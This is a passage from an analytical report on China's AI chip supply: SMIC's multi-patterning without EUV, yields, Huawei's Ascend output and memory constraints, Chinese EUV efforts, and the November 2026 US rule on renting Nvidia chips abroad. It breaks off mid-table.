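In practice, EUV machines operate at a somewhat higher k1 and reach about 13 nanometres. These figures are the widths of single lines. Lines need gaps of about the same width between them, so the distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is about twice the line width. A single DUV exposure can therefore print lines at a pitch of about 80 nanometres.

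A single exposure can print wires at a pitch no finer than about 80 nanometres, which is not nearly fine enough for a modern AI chip. The Kirin 9030 is made with SMIC's N+3 process, the most advanced in China, and Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in its finest wires. Some of the wiring higher up in the chip had a pitch of 80 to 82 nanometres, right at the single-exposure limit.

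### Finer patterns from older machines

SMIC gets below 80 nanometres by using each printed line as a template. It prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film, and then removes the line itself. The film on the two sides remains, so there are now two lines where there was one. Doing this again produces four. For the thin fins of silicon that form the transistors, SMIC seems to print lines 128 nanometres apart and double them twice:

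128 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 32 nanometres

The finest wires also appear to need two rounds of doubling, while the next layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need one. TSMC's older N6 process, which Ahmad and Wagner used for comparison, has more widely spaced wires, at about 40 nanometres, and needs only one round.

The manufacturer must then cut the lines into separate wires, which takes more exposures. It can also split a complicated pattern across several masks and expose them one after another. Either way, the wafer spends more time in the lithography machine. If a layer takes three exposures instead of one, the machine can finish only a third as many of those layers a day.

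Every exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each extra step can ruin the chip. If the extra patterning added 100 steps and each spoiled one chip in a thousand, together they would ruin about 10% of the chips (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90).

Even without EUV, N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. But N6 is several generations old. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer TSMC process that fits about 224 million, about twice as many as N+3.

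The Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of power. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt. Some of this gap comes from Apple's better core design, so the difference between the manufacturing processes is smaller.

SMIC can still improve its chips a little without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and a later N+5 about 164 million. They expect each process to be harder and more expensive than the one before.

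### Yield

A speck of dust or a badly etched wire can ruin a whole die. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the share of dies that have none:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Here e is about 2.718. The share falls quickly as area grows, because a larger die has more places for a defect to land. The table below illustrates this with two invented defect rates, since SMIC does not publish its own. The die sizes are roughly those of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, and its successor, the Ascend 950.

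| Die size | Dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.3 defects per cm² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 41 (51%) | 11 (14%) |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 96 (67%) | 43 (30%) |

Tripling the defect rate cuts the number of good large dies by almost three quarters. Real yields would be higher than calculated because designers include spare circuits and can switch off faulty ones.

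The research firm SemiAnalysis reports poor yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes and attributes them to the immaturity of the process, the export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. The 910C and the 950 each contain two main dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller in the 950 to improve yields, because it now relies much more on SMIC. The smaller dies give about 2.4 times as much working silicon per wafer at the higher defect rate in the table, but they leave less room on each chip for arithmetic circuits.

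Poor yields alone do not explain why Huawei makes so few Ascends. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take 3 million good dies. At 43 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need about 70,000 wafers a year, or 5,800 a month, roughly a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026.

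Huawei cannot use all of that capacity for AI chips, because it also needs wafers for phones and, by Liang and Li's count, 15 chipmakers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class production. A smaller designer could therefore be short of wafers while Huawei's main shortage is of something else. The investment firm Bernstein expected little growth in Chinese GPU manufacturing capacity until around 2027, according to Geopolitechs.

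SMIC is busy, but its AI chip output is hard to judge from its financial results. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, as James reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, as Ma reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Both figures include older processes. The AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the growth included controllers and specialty memory, which support AI chips but don't run the AI computations themselves.

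### Access to foreign foundries

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US rules cut it off in 2020. It later used shell companies to get TSMC to make Ascend dies, according to 3DTested. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies and expected them to run out within nine months, according to The Decoder. Each 910C chip takes two dies, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 therefore overstates what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

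In January 2025 BIS responded to this kind of evasion with its Foundry Due Diligence rule. When a designer without US approval orders a chip made with a process of about 16 nm or finer, the foundry must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption, for example by having a trusted packaging company confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A designer hiding behind a shell company would then also have to deceive the packaging company, or find another way to pass off a large AI chip as a small one.

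BIS narrowed those options in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the routes still open to foundries and packaging companies depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

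These provisions mostly affect Chinese designers that use factories abroad, including those ordering ordinary processors made with an advanced process. The provisions do not reduce what SMIC can make. If they push more designers to SMIC, competition for its wafers will get worse.

### Controls on chipmaking tools

SMIC relies on DUV because no Chinese foundry has been able to buy an EUV machine. ASML, the only company that sells them, needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. The US government began pressing the Netherlands to block sales to China in 2018, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

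The Dutch government also started requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September 2023, and took over the licensing of two older models a year later. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning wafers and for depositing and etching thin films. The United States added its own controls in 2022 and 2024. The 2024 rules covered some equipment made in other countries but exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own licensing systems.

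Export controls have more effect when several countries impose them, because a production line needs many kinds of machine. A foundry with excellent lithography still cannot make advanced chips without the right etching tools. If one country restricts a tool but another sells a good substitute, the first country mostly loses business.

The main weakness of the export controls is that the same DUV machine can make both old and advanced chips. A foundry might buy one to make 28 nm car chips and later use it with repeated patterning to make 7 nm-class AI chips. SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that the American rules were too loose to stop China, noting that Chinese companies were still importing billions of dollars of advanced equipment. SMIC's N+3 process largely supports that criticism, though the controls have made progress slower and more costly. SMIC also still needs parts and maintenance for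 its foreign machines, so new limits on servicing could reduce production at existing factories.

The spread of SMIC's methods creates another problem for export licensing officials. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong on government orders. Huawei has also been building its own factories. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected that these might match or exceed SMIC's capacity within a year, but in August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Either Huawei's factories were behind schedule or he was counting only companies that make chips for others.

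Congress could tighten the limits further by passing the MATCH Act with the annual defence bill.

### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit on Huawei's output. The memory consists of stacked dies that the manufacturer has to join with thousands of vertical connections, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have years of experience with this, while ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, are just starting.

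Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the US restrictions of December 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 10 million would be enough for 1.25 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, after which Chinese chip designers will have to rely on domestic production and smuggling.

Huawei has adapted by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei calls this its own high-bandwidth memory but hasn't explained how it is made. Epoch AI infers from an apparent photograph of the chip that the memory is closer to the cheaper kind found in phones. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes and delivers 4 terabytes a second, which does require high-bandwidth memory.

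The two versions suit different parts of inference. When a user sends a long question, the model can process all of its words together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters, and slow memory matters less. Huawei designed the 950PR for this work. Writing the answer needs faster memory, so Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 assumes that CXMT and XMC will supply enough memory for 240,000 units of the 950DT, which may be too optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Without those chips, the estimate would fall from 1.5 million to about 1.26 million.

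Domestic supply should grow quickly from this low base. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from using 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11%.

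More memory helps Huawei less as its chips fall further behind Nvidia's in speed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects the computing power Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte to rise from about three times Huawei's to nine times. By 2028, Huawei's slower chips would be nearly as big a problem as its shortage of memory.

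### Packaging and servers

The dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, usually another piece of silicon. Nvidia uses TSMC's version of this technique, CoWoS, for its best chips. US sanctions bar Huawei from using CoWoS, so it depends on Chinese packaging companies instead.

Huawei's roadmap has performance doubling with each of the next two generations, but moving from the N+3 to the N+4 manufacturing process would increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages fail more often. In a package with two main dies and eight memory stacks, if the factory attaches each one successfully 99% of the time, about 90% of the packages work. At 97%, only 74% do. A failure late in the process can also waste memory that Huawei can hardly replace.

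Huawei is more competitive at connecting finished chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends through a very fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026. A customer can use many slow chips in place of a few fast ones if the work divides easily among them, but this takes more electricity and equipment. In the largest system, distant chips also share connections that may become congested.

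Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the company's biggest installations, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Training models on Chinese chips

Developers who switch from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN have to rewrite their code, then find out why the new version is slow or gives wrong results. Huawei released CANN in 2018, but programmers still find it harder to use than CUDA. These problems matter most in training, where a fault in one chip can interrupt thousands of others.

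DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

According to a Reuters report relayed in *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its next major model, V4, and several weeks to adapt its software, but didn't offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Chipmakers normally use such access to make a model run efficiently for users, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. An unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips for training, but Reuters could not establish how the official knew.

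Zhipu had more success with the image-generation model that it said it created on Huawei chips alone. This shows that an Ascend system can complete a serious training project. But image generators are usually much smaller than the leading language models and need fewer chips working together. A company that tried the same thing and failed would also have little reason to announce the failure.

Software may improve faster than hardware. Nvidia's engineers have learned a lot from demanding customers, who find faults and push the chips to their limits. Huawei will benefit in the same way as more Chinese developers use its Ascend chips, whether by choice or because they can't get anything else. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun and notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

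### How many chips, and how good

Estimates of Huawei's output agree fairly well for 2025 but depend heavily on what one counts:

| Source | Period | Ascend chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000 shipped |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 (projection) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 produced |
| Consultant quoted by Geopolitechs | As of December 2025 | 500,000 to 1 million shipped |
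| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million produced |
| Epoch AI, counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 2026 | 240,000 produced |

The last two rows differ because the higher figure includes 750,000 Huawei 950PR chips, which don't need high-bandwidth memory, and about 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory. The higher figure is the better guide to how much computing power China will gain in 2026. The 240,000 figure is a better guide to what China could sustain if smuggling stopped, though it leaves out the 950PR, which Huawei may be able to make entirely from domestic parts.

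Other Chinese designers make far fewer chips. The consultant put shipments by Cambricon, one of Huawei's main domestic rivals, at 70,000 to 80,000 in 2025 and expected about 150,000 in 2026. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate Chinese sales of AI server chips as Nvidia retreated. They could do so without producing many chips by world standards because Nvidia was selling so little in China.

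How the Ascend 950 compares with Nvidia's chips depends on the measure. It performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000, about half that of the H100 or H200. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 performs about 3.4 times as many per dollar, but the two are level on memory speed per dollar. An Ascend can therefore be a reasonable purchase for some kinds of inference, even though it is a poor substitute for Nvidia's chips in training.

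At the Council on Foreign Relations media briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* in December 2025, Chris McGuire, the former US official who later criticised the H200 licences, said that Huawei's next chip would be worse than its current one and that China would not field a chip as good as the H200 until 2028. The first prediction fits the 950's smaller dies. The second now looks slightly pessimistic. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters. If the 960 doubles the 950's speed as planned, it will have a total processing performance of about 16,000, just above the H200's 15,832. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) said the 960 would be on sale in 2027.

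A launch date is weak evidence of supply, and Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand. Some of the announced gains also apply only to certain work. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that one version of the 960 would have twice the expected speed with 4-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for many training tasks. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, accounted for the faster roadmap and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

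Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said this would let Huawei start making "1.4-nanometer" chips by 2031 without EUV, while TSMC plans to mass-produce such chips in 2028, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the two chips are not equivalent, because Huawei adds up the transistors in all the layers. Ahmad and Wagner counted the same way for an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, well above the 295 million that Huawei is aiming for in 2031. Huawei also does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

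### China's own lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026 for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). If the machines prove reliable, Chinese foundries will depend less on ASML for new machines and could expand with less fear of further controls, but they would still face the 80-nanometre limit. An earlier Chinese DUV machine, announced a few years ago, gives reason for caution about reliability. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in October that he had not heard of anyone using it for mass production.

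EUV is much harder. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left, so the machine needs a very powerful source and nearly perfect mirrors.

A secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines, and Huawei helped coordinate thousands of engineers across the wider project. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* explained that the team had used parts from older machines and struggled to match the mirrors made by the German company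 Zeiss.

In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The sources in ASML's production machines deliver 250 watts or more. If printing speed were proportional to power, a machine that handled 160 wafers an hour at 250 watts would handle about 10 at 15 watts.

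The forecasts range widely, partly because they refer to different achievements. The government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Langdao Silex promised to commercialise its light source, which is only one part of a machine, in three to five years, or by 2029 to 2031. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines after 2030. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable machine within a decade.

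The people giving the more optimistic dates have something to gain. Ahn suggested that Beijing might be publicising its prototypes to persuade Washington and its allies that the controls were pointless. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results and attract money.

ASML's history also supports the later dates. It delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and foundries did not begin mass production with the technology until 2019. China could move faster because it knows the approach works and has hired people who helped develop it. But even if the Shenzhen machine prints a working chip in 2028, Chinese foundries would probably need several more years before they could mass-produce AI chips with EUV.

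## Renting Blackwell and Rubin chips outside China

While the two governments were still deciding on the H200, Chinese companies were seeking access to chips two generations newer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* cites a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report that they were negotiating to rent systems built on Nvidia's Rubin chips in data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Nvidia had introduced Rubin that month, with the first systems due in the second half of the year. At the launch it named American customers but no Chinese ones.

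Rubin is much faster than the earlier chips, going by Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 (Hopper) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 22,000 |

One Rubin chip does nearly nine times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200 and almost four times as much as a B200.

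Chinese companies could not buy Rubin chips. Trump had left Blackwell and Rubin out of his December offer, and Rubin's total processing performance (TPP) is far above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not have bought them either, because the 2023 rule also covered companies with a Chinese parent. Some companies became unsure whether the rule still covered such subsidiaries after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

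### How renting works

In a typical rental, an operator from outside China buys and owns the servers and installs them in its data centre. A Chinese company or one of its foreign subsidiaries leases computing time on them. Its engineers upload their code and data over a network and train the model on the remote chips. They can then download the model's parameters and run it in China on other chips. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up only one terabyte, so they are easy to move.

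Renting the chips abroad was generally legal because American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time doesn't receive the chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company in Shenzhen could therefore use a B200 in Malaysia, even though BIS would have refused to license the export of one to the company.

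Tom's Hardware wrote in January that such rentals had generally been considered legal until the middle of that week. The H200 licensing rule, released that week, restricted remote use of the chips licensed under it but did not ban Chinese companies from renting other chips abroad, which they could still do until November.

Renting also avoided the delays in Beijing, because the chips never entered mainland China and the NDRC had no import to approve. Officials could still have discouraged a lease through window guidance.

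### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asian data centres in November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Semafor said the servers used H20s, which would be an odd choice because operators in Southeast Asia could get better chips. It may have confused the chips in the data centres with the H20, whose restriction in April had encouraged companies to go abroad.

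ByteDance, at least, had access to better chips. It had been leasing servers with H100s in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which relayed another Wall Street Journal report. A group of investors, including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, had set up Aolani in late 2023.

In 2026 the two companies were planning a much larger project, with about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200s. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said that its customers did not own the chips or have any claim on them, and that it followed all the export rules. Nvidia likewise said the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries".

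The cluster would be very big by the standards of what ByteDance could get at home. Measured by TPP, 36,000 B200s are equivalent to about 82,000 H200s:

36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 82,000

That is more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS licensed ByteDance to buy, and about eight times the 10,000 or so H200s that it received in August. ByteDance had also discussed using more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. It wanted the Malaysian chips for research outside China and to serve customers abroad. This is plausible, since it earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. But researchers in Singapore can develop a model that the company also uses in Beijing.

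The Journal's reports described plans and negotiations, so they don't show how many of these B200s ByteDance ended up using. The evidence for Rubin is weaker and doesn't show that a Chinese company completed a deal. The January report covered only talks, and ByteDance's known arrangements in Malaysia and Indonesia involved older chips.

### Drawbacks of renting

A company that rents chips depends on the operator's timetable. It may have to share them, wait for them or accept fewer than it wanted, and it has less freedom to adapt the system to its own software. Tom's Hardware contrasted this with the big American cloud companies, which can reserve huge clusters for long training runs. Insiders told the Journal that renting Blackwell chips had been expensive and awkward.

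These problems probably matter less to ByteDance than to a start-up. A customer that can fill 500 identical systems can ask the operator to build to its needs, while a small laboratory has to take whatever capacity is left. Tom's Hardware also accepted that Chinese developers could train their models without much trouble if they rented enough systems.

Moving the training data abroad is a modest technical problem. Tang mentioned training sets of up to 100 terabytes at the summit, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send in about 22 hours. Distance does not slow training much, because the chips exchange their results inside the data centre. The legal problem is harder, because China restricts exports of personal data and other data it considers important. A company may therefore have to leave some of its Chinese users' records out of a training run abroad.

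The biggest risk was that the US government would change the rules. A company that rents chips, unlike one that owns them, can lose access as soon as the operator has to stop serving it. For this reason, someone who wants to limit China's AI development could even prefer rentals to sales.

### Megaspeed and the pressure for a new rule

American officials had worried about Chinese use of chips abroad since at least 2024. That year the US government made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, according to The Decoder. In return, G42 kept its access to Nvidia chips and received a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

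Members of Congress wanted a general solution. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that controls on physical exports still let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). His Remote Access Security Act passed the House but had not become law.

Chips were also allegedly leaving Southeast Asian data centres for China. In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Smuggling was already illegal and renting was not, but an operator with many Chinese customers could be suspected of both.

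Megaspeed, the Singapore company linked to Jensen Huang's resignation, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It had reportedly agreed deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The Commerce Department said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents and Singapore police also inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and all of these allegations remain unproven.

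The case set two members of Trump's cabinet against each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A few days after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote-access rule. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

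### The licence requirement for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates how chips are used after they are exported, rather than declaring that renting them out is itself an export. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries and access through an intermediary. It applies wherever the overseas data centre is.

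"Significant" means more than 12 million in total TPP. If the chips' individual scores are simply added up, an operator could provide Chinese companies with the following numbers before it needs a licence:

| Chip | Largest number below the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| H200 | 757 |
| B200 | 333 |
| Rubin | 85 |

The planned cluster in Malaysia would exceed the threshold about 108 times over. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as one, according to Morrison Foerster.

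A data centre that had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips needs a licence if it later serves them above the threshold. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made equipment, without the exemption that American export rules often give foreign products containing only a small share of US components.

The rule is less clear for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. They have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty is losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made contestable claims about the legality of earlier deployments. Some operators may therefore hesitate to apply, because they would be disclosing to BIS the customers they had before the rule.

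BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on shipping Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, which still carries a presumption of denial. ByteDance could therefore still get legal access to B200s in Malaysia if BIS licensed it. The rule covers overseas data centres and does not appear to stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States.

An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. But an operator would have to make sure its customer was not also training language models on the same chips, and the research and AI services that ByteDance planned in Malaysia do not sound like recommender systems.

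### The five countries and the deadlines

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files reports. The exemption covers only the requirement for these five countries, so if Microsoft gave ByteDance access to 1,000 B200s in Singapore, the separate requirement for serving Chinese companies would still apply.

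Some early reports confused the deadlines. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the rule would take effect 90 days after publication, but the 90 days are only for data centres that were already serving companies from the embargoed places. The main dates are:

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
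| 1 December 2026 | First monthly reporting cycle begins under the exemption for American companies |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving the restricted companies need a licence |

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives the reporting date and the February deadline. Some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period.

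### Objections to the rule

Because American companies are exempt, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips into Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. BIS can more easily punish a company based in the United States, which may justify some difference in treatment. But even a Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers bears the cost and delay of applying because of where it is based.

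Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to Washington about "trusted access" for its companies. Garekar said the rule could also work against American diplomacy, since Washington wants Southeast Asia to adopt American technology. Gayed was much more enthusiastic, calling the rule deregulatory because it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and its limits on chips for more than 120 countries. He presented the advantage for American companies as a benefit to investors.

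The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models, but BIS has now repealed that provision. Under the new controls, a Chinese company that trains a model abroad, either below the threshold or with a licence, can therefore still take the parameters home unless a licence condition forbids it.

Operators are likely to object to the threshold and to the rule on linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster identified as key subjects for public comments. A cloud company with 20 connected sites may have to add up small amounts of Chinese use at each. It also has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a buyer can use several layers of companies to hide a Chinese parent.

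BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, citing its powers under a 2018 export control law. Its authorship was also controversial. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Officials who don't normally write export regulations may have been more likely to leave ambiguities in the rule.

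### Expected effects

Malaysia has the most to lose from closer scrutiny of AI chips. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that such scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Operators don't have to publish their tenants, so the share of the region's capacity that depends on Chinese companies is uncertain. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimated that 32% of working capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely. She put the Chinese-linked share above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. These percentages cover data centres of all kinds, so they don't show what fraction of the region's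 AI chips Chinese companies use.

Garcia Herrero expected data centre owners to suffer more than banks. Bridge and DayOne, which have close ties to ByteDance, hold 35% of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators. They need licences to keep their main tenant and, unlike American companies, to import more chips. Banks are also exposed, though some of the risk is in China. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in the region.

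American cloud companies could take over some of the space that Chinese tenants leave. Chinese companies could also try to rent elsewhere, but the licence requirement would still apply. Garcia Herrero noted that deals in Japan were already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland might be covered.

For China, the main loss would be in training. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips abroad would provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and perhaps 32% in 2027, as Garcia Herrero relayed. About two thirds of the overseas rental demand was in Southeast Asia. If the computing power is divided in the same way, the region supplies about 15% of China's total:

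0.23 × 2/3 ≈ 0.15

Chinese companies will not necessarily lose all of that, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule exempts recommender systems and small rentals. But Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by the time the rule took effect, so companies that lost rented chips could not easily replace them with imports.

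## How a shortage of chips affects Chinese models

A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia can still run its existing models, because it has their parameters. A shortage later affects how good the next model is and how soon it arrives.

### From fewer chips to weaker models

With fewer chips, the arithmetic operations needed to train a model take longer. Epoch AI has estimated the number of operations used to train several models released in 2025. The last column below converts these estimates into training time on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed with 16-bit numbers.

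| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
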